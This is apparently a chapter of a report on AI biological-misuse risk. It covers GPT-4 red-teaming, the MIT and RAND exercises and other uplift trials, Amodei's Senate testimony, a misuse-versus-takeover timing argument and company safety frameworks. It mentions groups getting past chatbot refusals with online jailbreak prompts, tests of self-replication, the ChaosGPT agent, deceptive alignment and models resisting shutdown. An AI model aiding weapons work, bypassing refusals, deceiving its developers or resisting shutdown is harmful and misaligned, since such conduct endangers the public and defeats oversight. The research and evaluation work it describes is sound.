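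This number counts predicted candidates, and the researchers didn't make any of them. To produce a weapon, someone would still have to check the predictions, obtain the ingredients and do the chemistry. The researchers were also experts who already had the model and knew how to use it. Still, the experiment showed that people can use the same knowledge to search for medicines or poisons, and that the only difference may be what the user asks for.

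A general language model removes the need for a specialized tool. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, could answer questions about chemistry, computer networks, tax law and thousands of other subjects in ordinary English, and it soon had millions of users. It could also give advice on weapons without being designed to, because its training data included the relevant knowledge.

A language model also helps in a different way from a search engine. Suppose a novice follows a published laboratory method and it doesn't work. A search engine can find more pages about the method, but the novice has to know which words to search for and which of forty possible mistakes to suspect. With a chatbot, he can describe the failure, get a list of likely causes, and ask for a simpler explanation of any he doesn't understand. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) describes three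 advantages of language models over search engines: they can combine many sources, adapt the explanation to a non-expert, and mention something the user didn't know to ask about.

The paper gives a historical example of the third. The Japanese doomsday cult Aum Shinrikyo tried and failed to make biological weapons. One hypothesis is that its lead scientist, who had a doctorate in virology, misunderstood a basic fact about the agent he was working with, which he could have looked up in a library but had no reason to check. In 2023 it was still unclear whether existing models taught such subjects better than search engines did.

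The ability to explain things makes a language model useful to students and doctors as well as attackers, so its developer can't simply remove it. The developer has to decide which explanations to refuse and whether it can tell a student from an attacker.

### Testing chatbots for weapons help

In August 2022, OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to red-team its next model, GPT-4. Red-teaming means trying to draw harmful output or behavior from a model to find its weaknesses. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, a March 2023 document on the model's risks, reports that more than 50 experts took part. Their fields included fairness, law and education as well as cybersecurity, chemistry, biological risk and nuclear risk.

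OpenAI had worried about fake news and spam with GPT-2, but for GPT-4 it had people probe the chatbot for information that could help someone develop, acquire or disperse nuclear, radiological, biological or chemical weapons. The weapons section ran to three pages. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things* (2023) suggested that OpenAI's announcement might be the first of its kind to cite NATO's definition of weapons proliferation.

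The experts used early versions of GPT-4 and versions with some safeguards. OpenAI then trained the model to refuse certain requests and built software to detect prohibited use. It reported that the early version could give more detailed guidance on harmful or illegal activities than previous models could. The released version was much safer, it said, though its protections were still "brittle in some cases". OpenAI found that GPT-4 was not vastly better than earlier models at cybersecurity tasks, but thought it might make some steps of an attack cheaper, such as writing messages to deceive a victim.

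These tests helped developers decide what to block by showing which answers the model would give, but they didn't measure how useful those answers would be to someone seeking to cause harm. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the red team did not try to estimate how likely anyone was to use the model to develop such weapons. Experts are also likely to find problems in their own fields, and OpenAI acknowledged that its choice of testers probably favored the risks that already concerned academics and AI companies.

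Besides testing GPT-4 for misuse, OpenAI had the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on misalignment, examine whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without human help. The center concluded that GPT-4 probably couldn't yet. The GPT-4 system card therefore covered both misalignment, the older concern, and misuse, the newer one.

A few months later, a class at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tried something closer to what a novice attacker might do. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) reports that three groups of three or four non-scientists had an hour to test whether GPT-4 and several other chatbots would help someone without training cause a pandemic.

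Within the hour, the chatbots had suggested several viruses, pointed the groups to published laboratory methods, and discussed how people obtain materials and outside help. They gave most of these answers without resistance. Two groups got around the occasional refusal with prompts available online, and the third, which said it was worried about laboratory accidents, met no refusals.

Soice and colleagues concluded that language models would make pandemic agents widely accessible, even to people with little or no laboratory training, as soon as scientists had credibly identified such agents. Their exercise can't support a conclusion that strong. It had no comparison group that used only a search engine, and participants could use search engines on their own devices, so it couldn't measure uplift. Participants had also heard experts lecture on biological risk, which a typical novice has not.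 Nobody tried any laboratory work, and people who have never had to follow written instructions may not notice what is missing from them.

Soice and colleagues described the study as a qualitative classroom exercise and acknowledged that chatbots could not yet guide a non-expert to a pandemic reliably. They attributed this more to limited public knowledge of which viruses could cause one than to the chatbots. They recommended that outside experts evaluate new models before release, that companies screen all orders for synthetic DNA, and that developers exclude from training data the most dangerous publications, which they estimated made up less than 1% of a major database of biomedical research. The exercise is best read as a test of the safeguards of early 2023, which it showed to be poor, and it remained unknown how much the chatbots would have helped a real attacker.

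### Amodei goes to the Senate

By mid-2023, misuse had become more prominent in some general accounts of AI risk. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues at CAIS divided catastrophic risks into malicious use, competition between developers, organizational failures and "rogue AIs", in that order, though they weren't ranking them by probability. The 2016 paper on accidents had mentioned "abuse" only briefly, near the end. Hendrycks and his colleagues' malicious use category included propaganda and oppressive surveillance, but they began with engineered pandemics and argued, much as Joy had, that when many people have access to a powerful technology, it takes only one of them to cause great harm.

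Amodei, who had by then left OpenAI and co-founded the AI company Anthropic, testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee on July 25, 2023. *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023) describes a six-month study in which Anthropic and outside biosecurity experts tested whether language models could contribute to biological attacks. They focused on difficult steps that require specialized expertise and that a person can't learn from Google or textbooks, which brought the study closer to measuring uplift.

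They found that the models of the time could fill in some of these steps, "but incompletely and unreliably". Anthropic responded by training its model to be less willing to answer harmful biological questions and by building systems to catch users who broke its rules. Amodei described the study to the senators only in broad terms and offered more detail in private. This was reasonable, because publishing a full list of what the models got right could be dangerous. But it also meant that the public had to take the company's word for the results, and Anthropic had an interest in appearing both powerful and responsible. Amodei said that the government officials and private researchers the company had briefed found the results disquieting, which offers some reassurance, though less than published data would.

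He then extrapolated, telling the senators there was a substantial risk that in two to three years AI systems could fill in all the missing pieces unless developers and governments took precautions. If that happened, many more people would be able to carry out a large-scale biological attack. Reuters' *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023) reported alarm among both Democrats and Republicans.

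Amodei grouped the risks of AI by how soon he expected them. The short-term risks, such as bias and misinformation, were already present or about to be. The medium-term risks, which he expected in two to three years, included large-scale misuse, especially in biology. The long-term risks came mostly from the difficulty of controlling systems that act on their own, and included the possible destruction of humanity. He told the hearing that the medium-term risks had the most "alarming combination of imminence and severity", as Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Amodei Warns US Senators of AI-Powered Weapons* (2023) reported.

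Amodei's recommendations followed the same order. Seven years after the paper on accidents, he asked Congress to give top priority to tests for misuse, specifically weapons and cyber risks, and added that tests could also measure whether a system was able to escape human control. He thought the long-term risks were real but too abstract for policymakers to approach directly, and that it might be best to deal with nearer risks first as practice.

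The two to three years in Amodei's forecast ended between July 2025 and July 2026. The broad part of the forecast, that AI would become much better at science and engineering, has held up well. The part about biology is harder to judge. Amodei predicted only a risk of an attack, and only if nobody put appropriate safeguards in place. Leading developers did add safeguards, so the lack of a publicly known attack of this kind doesn't show whether he was right. Nobody can safely test whether a model supplies every missing piece, since that would require someone to build the weapon, so controlled trials have relied on plans and harmless substitutes. In April 2025, Shah and colleagues still considered AI's contribution to biological risk very uncertain. Amodei was probably right that the danger would soon be serious enough to plan for, but no public evidence shows that models can fill in *all*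 the missing pieces for an untrained attacker.

### The argument that misuse comes first

Misuse comes first in this order of priorities because it seems to require much less capability than a takeover by the model itself. To help with a weapon, a model has to be good at only one or a few difficult subjects, since a person supplies the motive and the money and does the physical work. Taking over the world against everyone's wishes would require a model to plan over long periods, acquire resources, avoid detection and overcome resistance, all without a willing human partner. If takeover does require more capability, and if capability rises gradually, models will become dangerous in the hands of malicious people before they become dangerous on their own.

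Language models improved in stages, contrary to the early expectation of a sudden jump, which would have left terrorists almost no time to use intermediate systems. GPT-4 was one such system. It was capable enough that OpenAI brought in weapons experts to test it, and it was sold to the public, but it probably couldn't keep itself running without human help.

Another early premise, that nobody knows how to give a superintelligence a chosen goal, may still be true. But misuse requires only that people can steer much weaker systems well enough to get useful work from them, and by 2023 they could. OpenAI trained GPT-4 with human feedback, which rewards the answers that people prefer. This made the model better at following instructions, and therefore more useful to attackers. The same partial success at steering let OpenAI train the model further to refuse harmful requests.

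How much it matters that misuse comes first depends on the length of the gap. Let M be the level of capability at which a steerable model gives an attacker serious help, and T the level at which an unsteerable model could take over. If capability rises at a steady rate v, then

length of the gap = (T − M) / v.

Amodei's testimony gives a rough idea of v. He measured the power of an AI system by multiplying the number of chips used to train it, their speed, and the effectiveness of the algorithms. He estimated that the number of chips was growing by a factor of two to five per year, their speed was doubling every one to two years, and the algorithms were becoming about twice as effective every year. Together, these estimates imply that power was growing by a factor of between 6 and 20 per year. If a takeover required, for illustration, 1,000 times as much power as serious help with a weapon,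 the gap would last about four years at the slower rate and a little over two years at the faster one.

A longer gap leaves more time for a catastrophe caused by misuse. If the chance of one were 1% per year, the total would be about 4% over four years and 18% over twenty. Someone who expects slow progress should therefore worry a good deal about misuse in the meantime, and can hope to work on misalignment with better models and more experience.

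Fast progress makes misuse more urgent because AI can seriously help attackers sooner, but it also shortens the time before misaligned systems become dangerous. If AI begins to speed up AI research, progress accelerates, and the gap between these two dangers could shrink to months. That would bring back much of the early view, which expected a sudden jump in capabilities, except that misuse might already have become possible before the jump.

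People shouldn't necessarily work on misuse first just because it becomes dangerous first. Suppose that making a very capable system safe takes ten years of research, and that misalignment becomes dangerous three years after misuse does. Researchers would then have to start on misalignment seven years before any model could seriously help an attacker. Misuse might also be the smaller danger, since an engineered pandemic could kill millions and still leave survivors to rebuild, while a permanent loss of control might not. Amodei's idea of treating near-term risks as practice partly answers this objection, because a company that learns to test a model for weapons knowledge before release will find it easier to test for signs of misalignment too. But training a model to refuse questions about viruses teaches its developer little about whether a far more capable system would pursue the right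 goals.

The order might not be so clear in practice, either. According to CAIS, a month after GPT-4's launch someone used it to run an agent called ChaosGPT and told the agent to destroy humanity. The agent collected material on nuclear weapons and wrote some tweets, but had no real ability to carry out the instruction. With a much stronger model, the same instruction could lead to both misuse and loss of control, because a person would have chosen the goal but might be unable to stop the system afterward.

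In 2023 nobody knew how close models were to enabling catastrophic misuse. The case for prioritizing misuse rested on a plausible argument about timing and an extrapolation. Firmer evidence would have to come from controlled trials of uplift, the added capability a model gives its users.

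## How much has AI helped people in biological uplift trials?

An uplift trial works much like a drug trial. Researchers recruit people who resemble the attackers they worry about, such as students who have never worked in a laboratory, and randomly assign them to use either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. Random assignment should make the two groups otherwise similar on average. Everyone works on the same task, which might be a written plan, a set of questions or laboratory work with harmless materials. The trial is less informative if the task is unrealistic. Graders score the results, ideally without knowing who had the model.

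Often the two groups score about the same. Such a null result can have several explanations, though people tend to read it as proof that the model doesn't help. The task may have been so hard that nearly everyone failed, the model may have refused to answer, or the participants may not have known how to use it. The trial may also have been too small. Suppose 5% of novices succeed with the internet and 10% succeed with a model, doubling their chances. In a trial with 75 people per group, that is about four successes against seven or eight, which is too small a difference to distinguish reliably from chance. A trial's power is its probability of detecting a real effect of a given size, and in biology trials it has often been low.

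### The trials of January 2024

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes a trial by RAND, an American research institute. Twelve teams of three researchers played attackers in four invented scenarios, one of which involved a doomsday cult. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two also had a language model, with a different model for each team. RAND didn't name the models, which dated from summer 2023. Each team had seven weeks to write a plan of attack, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on it.

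Four biology experts and four security experts judged the plans on a scale from 1 to 9. The biologists scored whether the biology would work, and the security experts scored whether the operation would. Mouton and colleagues then combined the two scores:

viability = √(biological feasibility × operational feasibility).

With this formula, a good score on one side can't make up for a very poor score on the other. One team with a model scored 4.50 for its operation but only 1.25 for its biology, so its viability score was 2.37. An ordinary average would have been almost 2.9.

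The internet-only teams averaged 3.52 and the teams with a model averaged 3.30. If the models made no difference, a gap at least this large would still occur by chance about 64% of the time. No plan scored in the range the judges called satisfactory.

The study's main weakness is its small number of teams. Only four had the internet but no model, and one of those spent the first page of its plan disputing its scenario. Mouton and colleagues thought that the people on a team mattered more than whether it had a model, and the results of three extra teams support this. Two teams with little experience of biology or language models finished last and third from last, although both had a model. A team of people skilled at getting around chatbots' refusals scored highest, at 5.24. But judging by the chat logs, this team seems to have succeeded by reading the scientific literature carefully. It also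 skipped the group review, which had lowered the other teams' scores by more than half a point on average.

One of the models in RAND's trial refused so many questions that its users went back to Google. This made the trial a realistic test of how much a public chatbot would have helped an attacker in 2023, but a poor test of how much the model could have helped if it had answered. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports a trial with 50 biologists who had doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group used GPT-4 as well as the internet, and the biologists among them had a research version that didn't refuse dangerous questions.

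Each person answered five written tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, and usually spent 20 to 30 minutes on a task. Graders scored the answers from 1 to 10 without knowing which came from people with GPT-4. GPT-4 raised the average accuracy score by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students. It also made answers somewhat more complete but didn't save time. None of these differences was statistically significant, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift".

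The trial can't show whether the model helps experts more than beginners, because the biologists also had a version of GPT-4 that was more willing to answer. In addition, a person who missed an early step got no credit for later steps in that part of the answer. As Matthew Walsh (2024) pointed out in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, someone who made one early mistake could therefore score about as badly as someone who knew nothing.

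Critics also objected to the statistics. A study that tests many outcomes will often find an apparent effect by chance. With ten independent tests at the usual 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false positive is about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). OpenAI therefore used a correction that requires stronger evidence from each test. According to Walsh, the results would have been statistically significant without it.

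The correction is standard practice, but it guards only against wrongly deciding that a model is dangerous, which leads a company to take some unnecessary precautions. Wrongly deciding that a model is safe is much worse, because the company may then give real help to an attacker. OpenAI itself discussed the limits of relying on statistical significance, and said that researchers still needed to work out how large an uplift would matter.

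Together, the two trials are decent evidence that the chatbots of 2023 didn't greatly improve people's ability to plan a biological attack. They can't rule out a modest benefit, and because neither trial included laboratory work, they provide no direct evidence about whether a chatbot helps someone carry out a plan.

### Models that outscored virologists

Laboratory work depends heavily on tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing a job and seldom write down. Many biosecurity experts had long considered it the main barrier to amateurs making biological weapons. Jasper Götting and colleagues published the Virology Capabilities Test in April 2025 to measure some of it. Test-takers typically read about a failed experiment, often with a photograph, and have to identify the likely reasons it failed.

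Each question offers several statements, and test-takers get credit only if they select all the true ones and no others. Someone guessing at random has a one in 16 chance of getting a question with four statements right, and about a one in a thousand chance with ten. Virologists who answered questions in their own specialties got about 22% right. In an interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, recorded in January 2026, the biosecurity policy researcher Richard Moulange said that the best model at the time of publication got about 45%, while even teams of experts got only about 40%.

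That surprised many people who had thought a chatbot couldn't have tacit knowledge. But the test has no human users, so it can't measure uplift. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes it as a measure of relevant knowledge, rather than of the ability to carry out misuse from beginning to end, and notes that it leaves out explicitly hazardous material. Beam's developer used only the 107 of the test's 279 questions that don't require images, so Beam's result isn't comparable with results on the full test.

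In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices this test and seven other sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some novices had only the internet, while others could also use several leading models from mid-2025. On the virology test, novices got 5.1% right without the models and 27.7% with them, which was better than the experts' 22.2%.

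Across all the problems, Zhang and colleagues describe novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, but that number is an odds ratio. The odds of an event with probability p are p / (1 − p), so the 5% accuracy of novices without models corresponds to odds of about 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of about 0.22, or an accuracy of about 18%. The models made novices roughly three and a half times as accurate, which is still a very large effect.

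The sample was small, however. Ten people without a scientific background did the multiple-choice and short written problems, and 47 people with technical backgrounds did the programming problems. A bigger concern is that people can do well on a multiple-choice test by copying the model's answer, while in a laboratory they would still have to carry out the work. The models alone often scored higher than the novices who used them, so the novices were at least partly copying the models' answers, and not always choosing the best ones.

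The novices with models did no better on one long virology problem, scoring 53% against 58% for those without. Zhang and colleagues suspected this was because they had given both groups the most important scientific paper. If so, models may help novices largely by finding the right source. However, an omission in the instructions makes this result less reliable.

Anthropic had also run trials in 2025 in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon. According to Zhang and colleagues, these trials showed notable uplift and contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections. The tasks took longer than a typical test question, so they were closer to what an attacker would do. But each trial covered a single model, and Zhang and colleagues complain that earlier uplift studies were extremely small, with as few as eight to ten participants. In a group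 of eight, one unusually good planner accounts for an eighth of the result. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and a high score for a plan doesn't show that anyone could have carried it out.

### 153 novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which novices did hands-on laboratory work. Earlier laboratory trials had involved ten people or fewer. This one had 153, most of them undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of experience in the main techniques. From late June to late August 2025, they could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory near Boston.

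The participants worked alone on five tasks that together resembled the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used only harmless substitutes and kept the tasks unconnected so that nobody learned to make anything dangerous. They told the participants what to achieve but not how, and had them choose materials from a list that included useless ones. They randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used a model.

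Hong and colleagues had announced in advance that their main measure would be how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) did so, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

The other results were somewhat better for the models. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, against 55.3% of the others, and they finished about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues split four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, more people in the model group than in the other group had completed 21 of them. Yet both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people with models came to see them as less helpful, while people without them grew more convinced that they would have helped.

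### Why the same figures fit no effect and a real one

The simplest summary of the main result is a risk ratio, the success rate with models divided by the success rate without:

(4 / 77) ÷ (5 / 76) ≈ 0.79.

People in the model group were about a fifth less likely to succeed, but this is not strong evidence in either direction because a change in outcome for three of the 153 participants could reverse it. If three more people in the model group had finished, the ratio would have been (7 / 77) ÷ (5 / 76), or about 1.38, which would mean the group with AI was more than a third more likely to succeed.

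Hong and colleagues report a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, which roughly means that any true ratio in that range would be compatible with the data. If the true success rate without models is 6.6%, the bottom of the range corresponds to about one success among 77 people with models, and the top to about 13. The trial therefore doesn't show whether models are a harmful distraction or a tool that more than doubles a novice's chances.

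The researchers had planned for more successes. They expected 18.8% of people to finish without models and 40.4% with them, which would have given the trial a 90% chance of detecting the difference. With the success rate they actually saw, they calculated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

To extract more information, they then pooled all five tasks. The main result contains one yes or no for each person, 153 in total, while the five tasks together contain 765. Their statistical model let the results of each task inform the estimates for the others, and allowed for some people simply being better at laboratory work. It estimated that language models multiply a novice's chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The top of this interval matches the earlier one by coincidence.)

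The interval includes 1, so it is compatible with no effect, but most of it lies above 1. The estimated probability of some benefit was 85.5%, which leaves 14.5% for no benefit or a negative effect. A modest benefit is therefore the best guess, though it is far from certain. The researchers added this analysis after the fact to make up for the low number of successes, so the result deserves a little less trust than one from a planned analysis.

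The 1.42 applies to a single task. For the core sequence of three tasks as a whole, the estimate from the same model was only 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Multiplying the single-task figure across the three tasks would wrongly give almost threefold.

The trial is much more informative about large effects. If the models of mid-2025 had made untrained people five or ten times as likely to succeed at a typical task, the pooled result would almost certainly have been different. This is strong evidence against the conclusion of the 2023 classroom exercise at MIT that chatbots would soon make pandemic agents accessible to people with no laboratory training, at least for the models available in mid-2025.

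### Newer models

The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, and Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026. By then Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6. Even during the trial, participants could use GPT-5 only from the 28th day of work and Claude Opus 4.1 only from the 35th. Careful laboratory trials take so long to run and analyze that their results will nearly always describe models that developers have since replaced.

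How much a better model would have helped depends on why people failed. In the DNA task, the models often gave wrong answers, and people with models requested the right materials no more often than people without them. A more accurate model could fix that. It would help less when someone understands the instructions but still contaminates the cells. People could also make better use of the models, since 40% of those who had them never showed them a picture of their work. But people who used the models more did no better in the cell-growing task, so more use alone may not be enough.

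Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. A determined attacker might work for longer than 156 hours, study at home (which the trial forbade) and use models with extra tools. But he would have to obtain materials and set up a laboratory, which the participants didn't have to do. The trial of Beam against Kimi K3 used newer models but included no laboratory work, so it doesn't provide a worst-case estimate either.

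### Did the early claims outrun the evidence?

The first prominent warnings came before anyone had published a comparison between AI and the internet. In 2023 the blogger 1a3orn reviewed the biological studies cited in a policy paper that argued for restricting open-weight models, which anyone can download. He found that the studies didn't support the paper's conclusion, partly because the MIT exercise had no comparison group.

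*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel et al., 2025) made a similar case after more trials had appeared, concluding that the science didn't support the popular concerns. Some of the researchers worked at universities and research institutes, and others at Cohere and Mistral AI, two AI developers with a commercial interest in the subject. The paper compared four studies: the MIT exercise, the RAND and OpenAI trials, and a brief report from Anthropic of "minor uplift" from Claude 3. Neither RAND nor OpenAI had found a statistically significant uplift, and Anthropic hadn't published enough detail for anyone to check its result. The evidence was also less independent than it seemed, because one contractor, Gryphon Scientific, had taken part in three of the four studies.

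They were right that the early evidence was thin, but they relied too heavily on the lack of statistical significance. In trials this small, a non-significant result is weak evidence that there is no effect. The newest model in their comparison was also from early 2024.

Their better argument is about the whole chain of steps between an idea and an attack. In simplified form,

P(attack succeeds) = P(good plan) × P(materials) × P(laboratory work) × P(release),

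where each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. Most trials have measured only the first. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a novice has a 50% chance of making a good plan, 10% of obtaining the materials, 2% of doing the laboratory work and 10% of releasing the result effectively. His overall chance is 0.01%. A chatbot that made his plan perfect would raise this to 0.02%.

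The risk has doubled to 0.02%, even though the chatbot didn't help with the hardest step. Peppin and colleagues would fairly stress that this is still tiny. Difficult laboratory work keeps the overall chance of success low, but help with other steps still raises it, unless the laboratory work is so difficult that the chance is practically zero. How much the increase matters then depends on how many people try.

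Few people have attempted biological attacks so far. Mouton and colleagues cite a database of nearly 210,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years, of which 36 used a biological weapon. Olvera, in *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, interviewed people with decades of laboratory experience about why such attacks are so rare. In their view, pathogens are hard to make and also bad weapons, because nobody can aim them or control when they take effect. Most people who want to cause harm will do better with a bomb or a cyberattack, and AI makes these easier as well. This argument is persuasive when applied to attackers with a political goal, but less so when applied to a doomsday cult, which may not mind that a virus spreads to everyone.

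Two of the experts in Olvera's article estimated how many Americans have the skills and access to misuse a virus's genome. One put the number in universities at 6,000 to 10,000, and the other put it at 40 to 70. They disagreed about how hard one laboratory step is and whether colleagues would notice somebody working at night. Their estimates of the risk without AI differ by a factor of about a hundred, so no one can say precisely how much AI adds to it.

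*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that it is dangerous to rely on the need for tacit knowledge as a safeguard at all. As evidence, it describes a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. His case shows that a motivated person can do difficult technical work outside a professional laboratory, though chemistry may be a poor guide to growing living things.

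The laboratory trial partly supports each side. Hong and colleagues had expected novices to struggle to grow cells, because the task depends on skills that people usually learn from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet-only group managed it. The core sequence as a whole, however, was much harder than expected. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted that 12% would complete it without models, about twice the actual rate, and 27% with them, about five times the actual rate. Tacit knowledge is evidently a serious barrier in some tasks and a minor one in others, and specialists aren't good at predicting which.

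### Do novices matter most?

Moulange, who worked at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Wiblin that trials had been wrong to concentrate on novices. Undergraduates are plentiful and cheap to recruit, and the companies' own industry body had built its thresholds around novices. He accepted that most trials had found little evidence that AI helped novices, but he thought the greatest danger came from people with real skills who can't yet do everything an attack requires, such as a biologist with a doctorate or a moderately capable group.

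Wiblin suggested picturing the chance of success as an S-shaped curve that rises with expertise. At the bottom, people fail whatever advice they get. At the top, they would succeed without it. In between, good advice can make the difference. Suppose that a model doubles everyone's odds of success:

| Chance without the model | Chance with the model | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 2% | about 1 |
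| 50% | about 67% | about 17 |
| 99% | about 99.5% | about 0.5 |

If this picture is right, trials with novices test the group in which uplift is hardest to detect, which would partly explain the null results. Who benefits most depends on the weapon. For the simplest attacks it may be novices, while for a weapon no one has ever made, perhaps only a state program is close enough to succeeding for AI to help.

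But the curve is an assumption and doesn't prove that novices are unimportant. Their chance of success doubles in the table, the largest relative increase, and they far outnumber biologists with doctorates. Moulange's argument needs evidence about trained people.

He pointed to Anthropic's trials with PhD-level biologists. In his account, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave them little uplift, Claude Opus 4 gave them a meaningful amount, and Claude Opus 4.5 brought them close to a critical threshold Anthropic had set in advance. A steady increase over three models is more convincing than any one small trial, because chance alone is less likely to produce it. The earlier trials offer weaker support. GPT-4 seemed to help biologists more than students, and RAND's inexperienced teams did badly even with a model. The novices studied by Zhang and colleagues don't fit the pattern. They gained enormously, though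 only at answering questions and solving problems on a computer.

Anthropic went further in June 2026, when *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* stated that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic still judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. The claim about uplift doesn't conflict with the laboratory trial, because a well-resourced group already has the money, equipment and trained staff that a novice working alone lacks. The claim is about the model without safeguards, so it doesn't show how much the public version would help such a group.

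Outsiders can do little to check a claim like this. As Walsh observed of the 2024 trials, people will suspect a conflict of interest when a company pays to study its own model, but independent researchers don't automatically get access to the unreleased or modified versions that matter most. Even the laboratory trial received money from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, which had a seat on the trial's advisory board but no authority over its design. In the most useful next trial, trained biologists would use a current model without safeguards while working on harmless materials in a real laboratory, and people outside the company would handle the design and grading. The trial would need many more than eight or ten biologists, and its organizers might have to keep some of the findings secret.

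## Why did company safety frameworks measure misuse first?

A developer has to decide whether to release a model long before anyone could finish a large laboratory trial with it. Since 2023, the leading AI companies have made these decisions under frontier safety frameworks, published policies that set out which capabilities require which protections.

Company safety frameworks all follow much the same procedure. The developer names a harm, such as a biological attack with a known virus. It then sets a capability threshold, the level of a dangerous capability at which it has to add stronger protections. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the ability to significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a chemical or biological weapon and use it to catastrophic effect.

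Next the developer runs dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could cause severe harm or help a person cause it. A low score doesn't prove that the model lacks a capability, because testers can miss it. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that had existed for many months before researchers showed that it did much better when prompted to reason step by step. Anthropic at first wanted a sixfold buffer in scale between the models it tested and any model that might be dangerous. It dropped this figure in October 2024 because nobody could predict with confidence how large the buffer should be.

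If the model reaches the threshold, the developer has to strengthen both the safeguards, such as filters that block harmful answers, and the security around the model's weights. The developer can't release the model until these protections are ready.

### From one paper to three policies

Shevlane and colleagues set out most of this procedure in May 2023. The 21 authors included people from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and the Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit that had tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself. They proposed testing both whether a model is able to cause extreme harm and whether it is inclined to, and they called the second kind of test alignment evaluation.

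"Model evaluation for extreme risks", a 2023 paper, listed nine dangerous capabilities, including cyber-offense, help with weapons, deception and "self-proliferation", a model's ability to break out and run copies of itself. It also proposed that developers treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it is misaligned. To release such a model, a developer would need very strong controls against misuse and very strong assurance that the model would behave as intended. The plan gave misuse and misalignment equal standing, though the researchers expected alignment evaluations to be the hardest to build.

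Anthropic published its policy four months later, in September 2023, and defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs) modeled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. OpenAI followed in December with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, which refers readers to a post about such policies by the Alignment Research Center's evaluation team. OpenAI rated the risk in each category before and after its safeguards and promised not to release any model whose risk was still above "medium", as Fortune (2025) reported. Google DeepMind became the third frontier company with a framework in May 2024, according to Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. Google DeepMind called its thresholds Critical Capability Levels.

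The companies adopted the tests of ability much more fully than the tests of inclination. This table sorts each framework's risk categories, in its first version and a later one, by the danger they address.

| Framework | Misuse | Misalignment | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 (September 2023) | Catastrophic misuse, especially CBRN weapons | None | Autonomous replication |
| Anthropic 3.4 (July 2026) | Known chemical and biological weapons; novel ones | Misaligned systems in high-stakes settings | Automated research and development |
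| OpenAI Beta (December 2023) | CBRN; cybersecurity; persuasion | None | Model autonomy |
| OpenAI 2 (April 2025) | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity | None | AI self-improvement |
| Google DeepMind 1.0 (May 2024) | Biosecurity; cybersecurity | None | Autonomy; machine learning research |
| Google DeepMind 3.1 (April 2026) | CBRN; cyber attack; harmful manipulation | None on its own | Misalignment together with machine learning research |

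Sorting these categories takes some judgment. Cybersecurity is in the misuse column because the companies mainly had human attackers in mind, although a model could also break into a network unasked. Autonomous replication is under "both" because a criminal could order a model to copy itself, or a misaligned model could do it without being told to. Even on a generous reading, none of the three companies began with a category that was only about misalignment.

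### How misalignment entered the frameworks

Google DeepMind was the first of the three to name the problem. Version 2.0 of its framework, published in February 2025, covered "deceptive alignment" alongside misuse (Google DeepMind, 2025). Deceptive alignment is when a misaligned model deliberately behaves well so that its developers will trust it. Version 3.0, in September 2025, had a broader section on misalignment, which Axios made its headline in *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). But the same update also added a misuse threshold for models that someone could use to change people's beliefs and behavior on a large scale. In April 2026 the company merged misalignment with machine learning research.

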